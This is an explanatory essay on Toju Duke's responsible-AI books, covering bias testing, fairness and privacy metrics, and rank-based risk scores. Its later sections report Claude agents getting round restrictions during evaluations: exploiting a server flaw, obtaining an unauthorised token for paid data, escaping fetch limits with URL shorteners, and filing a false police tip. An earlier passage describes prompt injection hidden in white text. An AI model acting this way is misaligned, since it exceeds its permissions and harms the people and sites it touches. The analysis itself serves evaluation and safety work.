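# Toju Duke's framework for responsible AI and diversity in AI development

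## Who is Toju Duke, and which dangers of AI does the work address?

Toju Duke is a London-based writer, speaker and adviser on responsible AI. She spent ten years at Google, where her last role was programme manager in the research division. Her main works are two books. *Building Responsible AI Algorithms* (2023) sets out a ten-part framework for teams that develop AI. *Responsible AI in Practice* (2025), written with the statistician Paolo Giudici, adds a risk assessment method called SAFE-HAI. Duke has also lectured and given interviews for several years, and founded Diverse AI, a nonprofit that tries to bring under-represented groups into the field.

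Nearly all of this work concerns harm that AI systems already do to people: wrongful arrests, unfair refusals of jobs and loans, confident falsehoods, and chatbots that worsen a person's distress. Duke has said far less about the possibility of AI one day threatening humanity as a whole.

### The basic terms

In European Business Magazine's *Championing Responsible AI*, Duke describes the aim as ethical AI, which benefits people and does them no psychological, mental or physical damage. Responsible AI is "the implementation and the practical side" of that aim. A working definition of responsible AI is building and using AI in ways that find and reduce foreseeable harms to people.

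Most of the systems in question are built with machine learning. Developers give a program a large number of examples, called training data, instead of writing rules for it to follow, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs fit the examples. The machine learning life cycle covers the stages from defining the problem and collecting data through training and testing to release and later monitoring. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

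Algorithmic bias means systematically worse or different results for some groups of people, and it often comes from the training data. Duke gave Silicon Republic the example of mortgage software built on data suggesting that people from certain postcodes could not afford a loan. The software then rejected more of them, even if nobody intended it. Developers look for such problems partly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks for scoring different models, or the same model before and after a change.

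### From advertising to Google Research

Duke studied sociology and political science in Nigeria, worked for a non-profit organisation as a secretary and then a digital media editor, and moved to the UK for a master's degree that led to a job in marketing. At Google, by her own account in Future Medicine's *Responsible AI an interview with Toju Duke* (2023), she was a specialist on advertising products and later the product lead for Google Travel in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She then took a training course in machine learning. When Pilkevich asked what prompted the change of direction in *Toju Duke on Why Responsible AI Is a Business Strategy, Not a Checkbox*, a podcast interview from about the start of 2026, Duke said the technology had fascinated her until she came across what inaccurate systems were doing to people from under-represented groups. She added that nobody can pull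 software off the shelf once it is out, as they could a faulty retail product.

Accounts differ on how long Duke worked in responsible AI at Google. She said two years in August 2023 and again to Pilkevich, whose own introduction gives three, as do promotional profiles such as Speakers Associates' *Toju Duke* and SpeakerHub's *Toju Duke*. The Record's *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms* wrongly describes her as a manager of Google's responsible-AI programme for "nearly a decade", which is roughly the length of her whole Google career, including advertising and travel. In about 2021, Duke told Silicon Republic that she had joined the responsible-AI team for 20% of her working time and had then moved to it full time on a six-month assignment. Counting from the part-time start could well give three years, which may explain the difference between two and three. Two is the safer figure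 for the research post itself, which she left in 2023.

### What the checks on Google's models involved

Duke told The Record about working with the team behind LaMDA, a family of Google language models built for conversation. Before release, the team ran benchmarks for accuracy, performance and bias. Some of these covered gender and professions, such as whether the model referred to a nurse as "he" or "she", or how often it mentioned a woman, a man or a non-binary person.

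The LaMDA paper lists sixty authors, including Duke. The Google Research publications page of her colleague Ben Hutchinson also lists her as an author of the paper on PaLM, a larger language model from 2022. Author lists this long do not show who designed which test, so the results are better evidence of the practice Duke worked in than of her personal contribution.

For the safety test described in *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) first wrote safety objectives based on Google's AI Principles, covering risks of harm and unfair bias. Crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, held 8,000 conversations with the model. Some were ordinary, some touched on sensitive topics, and in some the crowdworkers tried to make the model break an objective, which is called adversarial testing. The team held back 1,458 turns from the adversarial conversations for evaluation,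 had the model generate new answers to them, and gave each answer to three raters. An answer passed if, for each objective, at least two of the three raters found no violation.

The largest model, with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), passed 88% of the time after its initial training on web text and dialogue. The team then used the crowdworkers' ratings to train the model to score its own draft answers for safety, and discarded drafts that scored too low. After this and some further training on looking up facts, the model passed 95.2% of the time. Failed answers in the test set fell from about 175 to about 70.

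Without the extra training, increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the score only from 84.8% to 88%. The smallest model reached 93.8% with the extra training. This is decent support for a premise of Duke's work, that safety takes deliberate effort and does not come automatically with a larger model.

However, the test would have missed the nurse problem, because raters judged one answer at a time and an answer that calls the nurse "she" breaks no rule. The bias appears only when someone counts the pronouns across hundreds of answers. Thoppilan and colleagues give a similar example, a model that rarely refers to women as CEOs in conversations about management, and concede that their method may miss such patterns. They also wrote their objectives for American society, and people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowdworkers.

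*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021), another Google paper Duke co-authored, did look for patterns of this kind. One of its tests was WinoGender, a benchmark in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that mention occupations. In "The nurse told the patient that he would return at noon", a model that relies on stereotypes may conclude that "he" is the patient. The GLaM model answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, against 64.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. It scored 70.8% on the "he" examples and 72.5% on the "she" examples, and 71.7% both on sentences that fit American occupational statistics and on sentences that go against them. Stereotypes therefore did not seem to be driving its errors.

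The same researchers then had GLaM complete prompts such as "She was very…" 800 times each and counted the descriptive words. "Pretty" was the word most associated with "she" but was not in the top ten for "he". The same model therefore showed almost no gender gap on one test and an obvious one on another, so saying that a model has passed its bias checks means little without naming the checks. Du and colleagues noted that the field had no consensus on how to measure bias. Their figures, like LaMDA's, come from models that are now several generations old, but they show what bias testing looked like at Google in Duke's time.

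### Three cases

Duke relies mostly on real cases when addressing a general audience. The University of Birmingham's *AI can improve lives, but only if it's built responsibly*, an account of a 2023 lecture, lists about a dozen, including Amazon's hiring tool and three that fail in quite different ways.

Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams as a result of facial recognition, and Duke treats the case as an example of bias in data. A single arrest cannot establish that, since any identification system will sometimes pick the wrong person. Establishing it would require comparing error rates between groups. The Record's interviewer cited a 2019 report in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that such software fell short in identifying minorities, and asked whether anything had changed since. Duke replied that awareness had grown, and that any other change was "not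 more than 5%, and it's not measurable". Pilkevich's episode notes later stated without qualification that bias in AI has improved by less than 5%, although Duke had made clear that the number was an impression.

The second case involves New York lawyers who were fined after submitting a legal brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Duke explained to Future Medicine that large language models tend to produce incorrect information with a high degree of confidence. Before ChatGPT existed, her former colleagues Thoppilan and others had measured a related problem in LaMDA. Among answers that made claims about the outside world, they calculated the share that authoritative sources could support, which they called groundedness. It was 57.9% for the largest LaMDA model after initial training and 73.2% once the model had learned to consult a search system, so more than a quarter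 of such answers still lacked support.

The third is the death of a Belgian man. Duke told Future Medicine that the man took his own life on the advice of a chatbot, which had encouraged it as a way to solve climate change. According to the Birmingham account, the conversations had gone on for six weeks. Duke's wording implies that the chatbot caused the death, but the sequence of events doesn't show how much it contributed, since somebody who spends weeks discussing self-sacrifice with a program may have been in serious danger already. Either way, the case exposes a gap in testing, because a rater who sees one answer at a time cannot assess six weeks of conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not capture slow harms such as a user's growing dependence on the system.

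By the time of the Pilkevich interview, Duke had added AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to the list of dangers. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, such as in white text on a white background, and an agent that reads the page may follow them and hand over the user's address or card details. Duke advises logging everything an agent does and never giving it full autonomy.

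### Extinction, halting and regulation

None of these cases involves existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Duke touches on it in a passage of her 2023 book that Verdict quotes: "AI is not 100% evil. It's not out to erase all of humanity." She then calls AI a necessary and beneficial technology that people have to adjust to and deploy safely.

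This does not answer those who fear extinction, because their argument does not require the AI to be evil. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport recounts the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI far more intelligent than people would doom them. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to builders who put a skyscraper on top of an ant heap but have nothing against the ants. Newport is unpersuaded and finds sloppy thinking and hyperbole in Yudkowsky's case. Others with experience in the field share the fear. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped establish the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, told the podcast host Rodriguez in September 2025 that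 he put the odds at roughly 25–30% for a future in which countries coordinate and democratic processes decide what values such systems should have.

Those odds are personal judgements, and the reasoning behind them matters more. Developers may build systems much more capable than any human, and nobody yet knows how to specify what values those systems will have. A system with the wrong values and enough power could then push humanity aside while pursuing other goals.

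Duke accepts something close to the second step. She told Pilkevich that generative AI is uncontrollable perhaps 70% of the time (an off-the-cuff figure) and that nobody knows why it produces some of what it does. She doubts the first step, calling AI "a half-baked product" and much of the talk around it hype, though she allows that it may improve. If the disagreement is about that step, a verdict on the products of early 2026 does little to settle it. The interview covers jobs, agents, suicides and weak regulation, but not extinction. Duke appears to have made no fuller statement on existential risk since the 2023 book.

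Steph Wright, who co-founded Diverse AI and heads the Scottish AI Alliance, makes a sharper complaint, that there is "far too much emphasis" on AI taking over the world. Wright told BusinessCloud that a human is involved in AI from its inception and that people need to take accountability for it. This is a good point about biased data, since somebody chose the data. It is a weaker response to the fear of takeover, which starts from human developers who build a system and then fail to control it. Wright offered no evidence on whether such fears draw attention away from present harms, which is a separate, empirical question.

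Duke said in the same BusinessCloud article that "we should not stop advancements" in AI, but "we should also do it right". Her position is coherent for the harms she has in mind, since better data, testing before release and limits on use would address most of them without a general stop, but it fits much less well with Krueger's estimate.

Verdict counts Duke among the experts who have called for tighter AI regulation for years. She told Pilkevich that a manufacturer cannot launch a laptop until it meets certain standards, while AI companies release software that has met none. The European Union's AI Act was only partly in force when she said this, and she complained that it kept changing. She wants the law to compel companies because she does not expect them to repair a released product voluntarily. In her view, bias tends to hurt groups too small to affect a large company's revenue, and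 fixing it takes money and research time.

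## What does the 2023 framework ask an AI team to do?

Duke wants laws that set a standard products must meet before release, and *Building Responsible AI Algorithms* (Duke, 2023) covers the work inside a company that would get them there. The book divides this work into ten parts under three headings. Responsibility, AI principles and data form the foundation. Implementation covers fairness, safety, humans in the loop, explainability, privacy and robustness, and the last part covers ethics. The order roughly follows the machine learning life cycle. Duke summarised each part in a few sentences for Future Medicine ten days before the book's publication, and the 190-page book may well go further on many points.

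### Before training begins

The opening chapter of Duke (2023), *Responsibility*, uses the word in its everyday sense of carrying out one's duty or job. For an AI team, this means people know which part of the system they answer for and what could go wrong with it. Duke also wants a culture of blameless post-mortems. After a failure, the team reconstructs what happened, what people knew at each point and which check should have caught the problem. It then changes the process without punishing whoever made the mistake. People who fear punishment tend to hide what they know, so the team usually learns more from a blameless review. Such a review doesn't suit every failure, though, since a manager who knowingly ignored a warning hasn't made an honest mistake.

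AI principles are a written statement of which applications an organisation will work on and which it will avoid. In the interview, Duke calls both responsibility and AI principles "the first step" towards a framework. The book puts responsibility first, which makes sense because principles change very little if nobody has to uphold them. A team also needs to translate the principles into something it can check, as the LaMDA researchers did with their safety objectives.

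The third part, data, covers accuracy, quality and compliance with the law, including copyright. Duke also wants teams to document their datasets, and Verdict reports that she advises companies to upload them to a public directory. Publishing medical records or private messages would conflict with the privacy part of the framework, so a team could safely publish at most a description of that data.

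Duke told Future Medicine about six kinds of bias, which she takes from the Centre for Critical Race and Digital Studies. Historical bias appears when accurate data record an unfair world, such as the gender pay gap. Representation bias occurs when some people are missing from the data or underrepresented. Measurement bias comes from wrong labels, and aggregation bias from lumping together populations that differ. The other two can occur even when a team has an excellent training set. Evaluation bias comes from a badly proportioned benchmark, and deployment bias arises after release, when people misunderstand what the system is for.

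### Fairness, and why a team has to choose

Duke asks the team to understand fairness metrics and protected attributes, and to test the model for them. A fairness metric is a numerical comparison of a model's decisions or errors across groups. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that law or policy forbids using as a basis for unfair treatment.

Suppose a model selects job applicants. Let A be the applicant's group (0 or 1), Y whether the applicant really is qualified (1 for yes), and Ŷ the model's decision (1 for selection). Demographic parity, as Dalhousie University's *M57*, a set of course notes on algorithmic bias, defines it, requires the same selection rate in both groups:

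P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity requires the same selection rate among the qualified:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

If one group of 100 applicants has 50 qualified people and another group of 100 has 20, a perfect model selects 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. It satisfies equal opportunity because it selects every qualified person, but it fails demographic parity because the selection rates differ by 30 percentage points. The table compares this model with three ways of making the selection rates equal.

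| Policy | First group selected | Second group selected | Wrong decisions | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 50 qualified | 20 qualified | 0 | No | Yes |
| 35 from each group, qualified people first | 35 qualified | 20 qualified, 15 unqualified | 30 | Yes | No (70% against 100%) |
| 50 from each group, qualified people first | 50 qualified | 20 qualified, 30 unqualified | 30 | Yes | Yes |
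| 35 from each group, with equal opportunity also forced | 35 qualified | 14 qualified, 21 unqualified | 42 | Yes | Yes (70% in both) |

Selecting 35 from each group means rejecting 15 qualified people in the first and accepting 15 unqualified people in the second. A different common rate would change who bears the mistakes but would not reduce their number. Between 20% and 50%, the first group loses one qualified person for each place below 50 and the second gains one unqualified person for each place above 20, so the total is at least 30.

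Both metrics can be satisfied at once, as the last two rows show, but accuracy falls. An employer with only 70 places would have to turn away six qualified people in the second group and take six unqualified ones instead, just to make the percentages match. In O'Reilly's *Why it's hard to design fair machine learning models*, Sam Corbett-Davies argues that when groups differ in their distribution of risk, enforcing equality on a standard metric can hurt the group it was meant to protect as well as everybody else.

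RStudio's *Starting to think about AI Fairness* (2021) describes another metric, predictive parity, which requires that the same share of the people selected from each group turn out to be qualified. Under the policy of selecting 35 people from each group, qualified people first, that share is 100% in the first group and 57% in the second.

The right metric depends on the decision and on how far the team trusts its data. The Dalhousie notes recommend demographic parity when the opportunity itself should be spread evenly, as with showing people a job advertisement, or when past discrimination explains the difference between groups. Equal opportunity makes more sense if the team can rely on the record of who is qualified. If biased managers produced that record, a model can satisfy equal opportunity perfectly and still repeat their judgements.

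Duke's summary gives no rule for choosing, and the publisher's description says only that readers will learn to "measure fairness metrics". The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness handbook* has users first work out which groups the system might hurt and how, then follow a decision tree to a definition and a metric. Even a good decision tree leaves conflicting interests to settle. The textbook chapter *Fairness* calls such discussions "necessarily political" because the people affected have different priorities. After an engineer has calculated the columns of the table above, someone with authority over the hiring policy still has to choose a row.

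### Safety and the people who judge it

In *Safety*, Duke (2023) starts from the wish not to be in danger "physically, emotionally, or mentally". A safe system, in her sense, therefore does not injure people or damage their mental health. She told her University of Birmingham audience about Alexa telling a ten-year-old to touch a live plug with a penny, which is a failure of physical safety. She also described a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities, which are closer to a failure of psychological safety.

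The book promises to teach teams to identify harms task by task and then run safety evaluations. A medical chatbot and a tool for summarising contracts can hurt people in different ways, so they need different tests. Verdict reports similar advice from Duke on bias, that benchmarks should match a product's possible uses. Adversarial testing may turn up harms that benchmarks don't cover because the team hasn't thought of them. The team uses the unsafe outputs it finds to build guardrails, such as a filter that blocks certain answers.

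Duke wants humans in the loop to help decide which outputs are unsafe, with a diverse group of annotators, people paid to label data or rate outputs, applying the organisation's policies. She also suggests reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, people compare several answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the first model to produce answers the second model scores highly. Duke called the technique new in 2023, and it has since become routine. She describes a human role mostly during development. For healthcare, she adds that medical professionals and users should help design and apply the system, but her summary doesn't require a person to approve individual decisions once a product is running.

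### Explainability, privacy and robustness

Duke describes AI models as black boxes whose decisions nobody can decipher, and recommends documenting and registering datasets and models. The book's subtitle uses the word "transparency", while the chapter on the subject is titled "Explainability", and her recommendation does more for transparency than for explainability. Good documentation lets an outsider see what went into a model and how the team tested it, but a rejected applicant couldn't learn from it why the model turned them down.

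For privacy Duke recommends differential privacy, without defining it. The standard reference is a 2014 monograph by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, which the survey *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) cites. The method adds random noise, so that the result would look almost the same whether or not the data included any particular person. Take a randomised procedure M and two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

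P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing the record can make a result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1 it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 5 up to 148 times, which is a very weak guarantee. At ε = 0 the result cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless.

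A smaller epsilon makes results less accurate. If a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is one patient at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but can ruin a count of 20. Strong privacy therefore tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, which are often the ones the fairness part is supposed to protect. The same trade-off appears in training, where developers limit how much any one example can change the model and then add noise to each adjustment. In language models, a guarantee that covers one document also doesn't fully protect someone whose address appears in fifty.

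Robustness means withstanding attack. Duke recommends transfer learning, which adapts a model already trained on another task, and adversarial training, which she says protects against attacks that corrupt a model's data. Adversarial training usually trains the model on inputs altered to fool it, paired with the right answers. This helps against doctored inputs after release, but it is less obviously a defence against tampering with the training data, for which a team would also need to control where the data come from. With transfer learning, the new model may inherit weaknesses from the old one.

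### Ethics comes last in the book but not in the work

The final part concerns people and resources that the product's users never see. Duke mentions the energy that large models use and the very low pay of annotators. She also told Future Medicine that most annotators have post-traumatic stress disorder after too much exposure to toxic content, but she gave no figures for this sweeping claim.

A team needs to address energy use and annotators' working conditions early, because it settles most of the energy use when it decides how large a model to train, and the annotators' conditions when it signs the labelling contract. The safety part of the framework is in tension with protecting these workers, because adversarial testing and safety labelling require people to read the worst things a model can produce. More human checking means more exposure to this material, unless the team limits shifts,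 pays for psychological support or uses software to screen the worst of it first.

### Is it too general to direct an engineer?

An engineer could fairly complain that the framework names the right subjects but doesn't explain how to make decisions about them. It recommends fairness metrics without a way to choose one, and differential privacy without a value for epsilon. More specific guidance exists. In *Responsible AI*, Lu and colleagues at Australia's national science agency promise design patterns (reusable solutions to recurring engineering problems) and an online repository to keep them up to date.

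The best reply is that no general book could supply those numbers, because the right epsilon for a census is wrong for a keyboard app. A framework is still useful if it makes a team notice that it has a decision to make. Duke also has beginners in mind. She told Verdict that companies lag behind researchers in understanding responsible AI and should take "baby steps". These points are a good defence of the framework as a checklist for a company that has never considered annotators' pay or tested for bias. They are less convincing for an experienced team, which would need at least a procedure for making each decision and a record of who made it.

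### An agent that gets around a restriction

The book appeared before AI agents came into wide use, so agents are a hard test of how widely its framework applies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to escape limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic attributes most of this to what it calls persistence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a Claude that cannot complete a task "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

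Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports an incident of this type. Without any human's authorisation, Claude requested a token, a kind of digital pass, and used it to query a dashboard whose data normally cost money. The data were public vote totals, and Claude neither saw nor changed any voter's registration record. The incident probably harmed no one physically or psychologically, so it barely counts as a safety failure by Duke's definition. But an agent that tries to get around access restrictions could do real damage in a system with more sensitive data or controls.

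Several parts of the framework would still have helped. AI principles could have stated which actions an agent must never take. Adversarial testing could have included tasks that the agent could complete only by breaking a rule, to see whether it would stop. A person in the loop could have approved the request for the token. Robustness, as Duke describes it, wouldn't have applied, because it deals with outside attackers and nobody was attacking the model.

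A second incident is a bigger problem for the framework because it happened during a test. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not form submissions. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later.

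The safety part of Duke's framework uses testing to find harm before it reaches the public. This works for a chatbot, because its bad answers stay in the laboratory, but an agent with live internet access acts on the world during the test. Listing harms task by task doesn't help much either when the task is to do something on a random web page. Testing such an agent requires a boundary it cannot cross, such as a copy of the web disconnected from the real one, and someone watching what it does.

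Anthropic's response points to the same gaps. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and it is changing how it trains its models. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that clearer instructions on targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic does not rely on clearer instructions alone, because users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. None of the ten parts of Duke's framework is devoted to limiting what a system can reach or to monitoring it after release, though she did recommend "ongoing analysis" for healthcare. Her more recent advice on logging and limited autonomy comes closer to covering these. The most relevant part of the 2023 framework may be the blameless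 post-mortem, since Anthropic's report is much like a public version of one.

### Does using the framework make systems safer?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing teams that use Duke's framework with teams that don't, and independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Duke acknowledged that the field was young. When Future Medicine asked her for the best examples of responsible AI in healthcare, she said she knew of none and offered recommendations instead.

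Some of the framework's components have their own supporting evidence. The LaMDA team's safety training measurably reduced unsafe answers, and differential privacy has a mathematical proof, so a company can justify using either without a trial of the whole framework. But other people developed those methods, and their success is little evidence for what Duke added, which is the selection of ten subjects and the claim that a team should work through all of them.

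Researchers could test that claim fairly easily by giving several teams the same model with planted faults, handing the framework to a randomly chosen half of the teams, and counting the faults each team finds. The trial would not show whether companies act on what they find, which may be the bigger obstacle. Duke told the Birmingham audience that people often ask her how to convince their manager to do responsible AI at all.

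## How does the 2025 book measure the risks of an AI system?

The main addition in Duke and Giudici's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2025) is numerical scoring. The book centres on SAFE-HAI ("Safe Human-centered AI"), a framework for assessing and managing risk. According to the publisher's summary, readers learn to calculate several statistical scores and then use a "taxonomy/scoring rubric" to identify risks and decide how to reduce them.

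The contents page lists accuracy, robustness and security, and explainability as technical risks, labelled internal to the organisation. It lists fairness and human rights, privacy, sustainability and human-centred AI as ethical risks, labelled external. Governance and a case study follow. The internal and external categories overlap in practice, since an inaccurate credit model harms both the lender and the applicants it wrongly rejects.

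Giudici and colleagues developed the statistics in separate papers without Duke. In *A rank graduation accuracy measure*, Agosto, Giudici and Raffinetti proposed scoring a model by the distance between predicted and observed ranks. In *RGA*, Giudici and Raffinetti (2024) credit the current version of the measure to a 2023 paper by Raffinetti alone.

### How to calculate Rank Graduation Accuracy

Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model's predictions put cases in the right order. It builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show inequality. They line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. Giudici and Raffinetti do the same with the outcomes a model is trying to predict. With n cases, the height of the curve after the first i of them is

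(y₁ + y₂ + … + yᵢ) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

where each y is an actual outcome. The method needs three such curves, which differ only in the order of the cases. The Lorenz curve runs from the lowest outcome to the highest, and the reverse curve from the highest to the lowest. The concordance curve follows the model's predictions, lowest first. A perfect ordering makes the concordance curve coincide with the Lorenz curve, and a completely backward one makes it coincide with the reverse curve. RGA is the area between the reverse curve and the concordance curve, divided by the area between the reverse curve and the Lorenz curve.

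Suppose a model gives four loans default risks of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the second and fourth borrowers default. If 1 means default and 0 means no default, the outcomes in order of predicted risk are 0, 1, 0, 1. All three curves have the same divisor, so the running totals are enough.

| Curve | Outcomes in order | Running totals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 7 |
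| Concordance | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Lorenz | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3 |

RGA = (7 − 4) / (7 − 3) = 0.75

Random predictions score 0.5 on average, so 0.75 is halfway between guessing and a perfect order. Giudici and Raffinetti prove that for yes-or-no outcomes RGA equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy. That area is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The example has four such pairs, and the model orders three of them correctly, which gives 0.75.

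For an ordinary approve-or-refuse decision, RGA is an old measure under another name. It adds something new when outcomes fall on a scale. If four loans lose £0, £1,000, £2,000 and £10,000, a model that swaps the two smallest losses in its ranking scores 0.97, while one that swaps the two largest scores 0.74. RGA penalises mistakes about big losses more heavily, which is usually what a lender wants.

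### The same idea for robustness and explainability

*On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the construction for any two lists of numbers, one supplying the values and the other the order.

Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR) compares two lists of predictions, one from before and one from after somebody disturbs the input data. Suppose the disturbance makes the model swap the ranks of the two loans it rated riskiest. The running totals of the original predictions, taken in the new order, add up to 420. They would add up to 400 if the order had stayed the same and 600 if it had been reversed, so RGR is (600 − 420) / (600 − 400) = 0.9.

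Duke (2023), in *Robustness*, described robustness as the stability of an algorithm's performance. RGR measures the stability of its predictions, which is slightly different because a model that makes the same errors before and after the disturbance still gets a perfect score.

Rank Graduation Explainability (RGE) measures how much the order of a model's predictions changes when developers remove a feature, such as an applicant's income. If the order barely changes, the feature gets a score near 0. A bank can use these scores to see which features its model relies on overall, but not to explain to an applicant why their application was rejected.

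The scores can also be misread. In the slides *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Giudici shows a report that AI agents wrote about a lending model. Gender had the highest explainability score, 0.1673, and race the lowest, 0.0001. The agents interpreted the race score as "a lack of understanding" of that feature's influence, but it more naturally means that removing race hardly changed the ranking. The gender score should have worried a lender much more, yet the agents called the model a reliable choice.

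### A test on bank salaries

*Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the scores to data on 473 employees of a bank. The data come from a 1987 study of discrimination, and Giudici and Raffinetti had used them before. The model is a linear regression that predicts how much each person's salary grew.

The model's RGA was 0.8925, so it was good at predicting whose pay would rise more. It was much worse at predicting by how much, with an R² of only 0.4023, meaning that it explained about 40% of the variation in salary growth.

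The robustness results were further apart. After the researchers swapped the top and bottom 5% of values in every input, the RGR was 0.7621, but an R²-style score, which compares the predictions themselves, was 0.0389. The average squared change in the predictions was about 96% as large as their original spread, but someone who saw only the RGR would think the model fairly stable.

The fairness result warrants more suspicion than the paper suggests. The R²-style measure is the difference between how well the model predicts for men and for women. It was 0.0277, and the rank-based version was 0.0462. The paper describes this as a limited degree of bias. But if the bank gave women smaller rises, which would be historical bias, a model that accurately predicts those rises will pass. Gender was the second most important feature by RGE, after education.

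### Right order, wrong probabilities

Halving every predicted risk in the four-loan example, to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, leaves RGA at 0.75 because the order is the same. The predicted risks now add up to one default, but two of the four loans defaulted. A lender that set interest rates from these predictions would charge far too little, and one that refused anybody with a predicted risk above 50% would approve all four loans.

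Giudici and Raffinetti acknowledge that RGA gives the same score to forecasts with the same ranks. They recommend it for predicting order and other measures when the actual values matter. They also see an advantage in ignoring the values, because this reduces the influence of a few extreme cases. Their defence is reasonable for a team deciding which 100 complaints to read first. Credit decisions usually need both the order and the probabilities, so a lender should report RGA alongside a measure of whether predicted risks match actual default rates.

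### One number for everything

In *A statistical package for safe artificial intelligence*, Babaei and Giudici (2025) offer free software that expresses each score as a percentage of "an ideal situation of full compliance". In his slides, Giudici also combines the three scores for each of five neural networks that predict bitcoin prices. The "Prob" column in the slides is one minus the product of the three scores, apart from a small discrepancy in one row. The table below gives the product of the scores, their simple average for comparison, and the typical prediction error.

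| Network | Robustness | Accuracy | Explainability | Product | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.105 |
| RBF | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.098 |
| NNAR | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.136 |
| LSTM | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.056 |
| GRU | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.044 |

Multiplying the scores makes RBF the best network, although its error is more than twice GRU's, while averaging them puts GRU first and almost hides its very low explainability. Neither method is a mistake, but each depends on a judgement about how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell which judgement the team made.

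In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) address a related weakness in earlier work, which reported the combined score as a single value with no margin of error. They trained two models on 700 cases from a well-known German credit dataset and tested them on another 300. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 2,000 new samples from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculated the scores for each sample. Because all the scores come from the same test cases, their errors can be correlated, and the method accounts for this.

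The intervals were fairly narrow, but the choice of average changed the scores a lot. The logistic regression model scored between 0.38 and 0.70, depending on which of four formulas was used to combine its component scores. If a regulator set the pass mark at 0.60, the model would pass with the ordinary average (95% interval 0.603 to 0.661) but fail with the geometric mean (0.492 to 0.567). The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Confidence intervals are an improvement, but they can't resolve a disagreement about which formula to use. A company should have to name its formula before it sees the results, and a minimum for each dimension would stop a high score in one from hiding a failure in another.

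### Fairness came late

The compliance score of Sokolov and colleagues combines accuracy, explainability and robustness but omits fairness, so a lender could score well without checking for discrimination. In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) acknowledge that fairness had remained "less formalized" than the other dimensions and propose a new version of Rank Graduation Fairness (RGF).

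Atif and Giudici's version compares a model's errors between groups. If the model gives an applicant a 30% chance of refusal and the lender does refuse the loan, the error is 0.7. They rank all applicants from the smallest error to the largest and track how each group's errors accumulate. RGF is close to 1 when the errors accumulate similarly across groups. Unlike demographic parity or equal opportunity, it doesn't depend on where the lender sets the cut-off for refusal.

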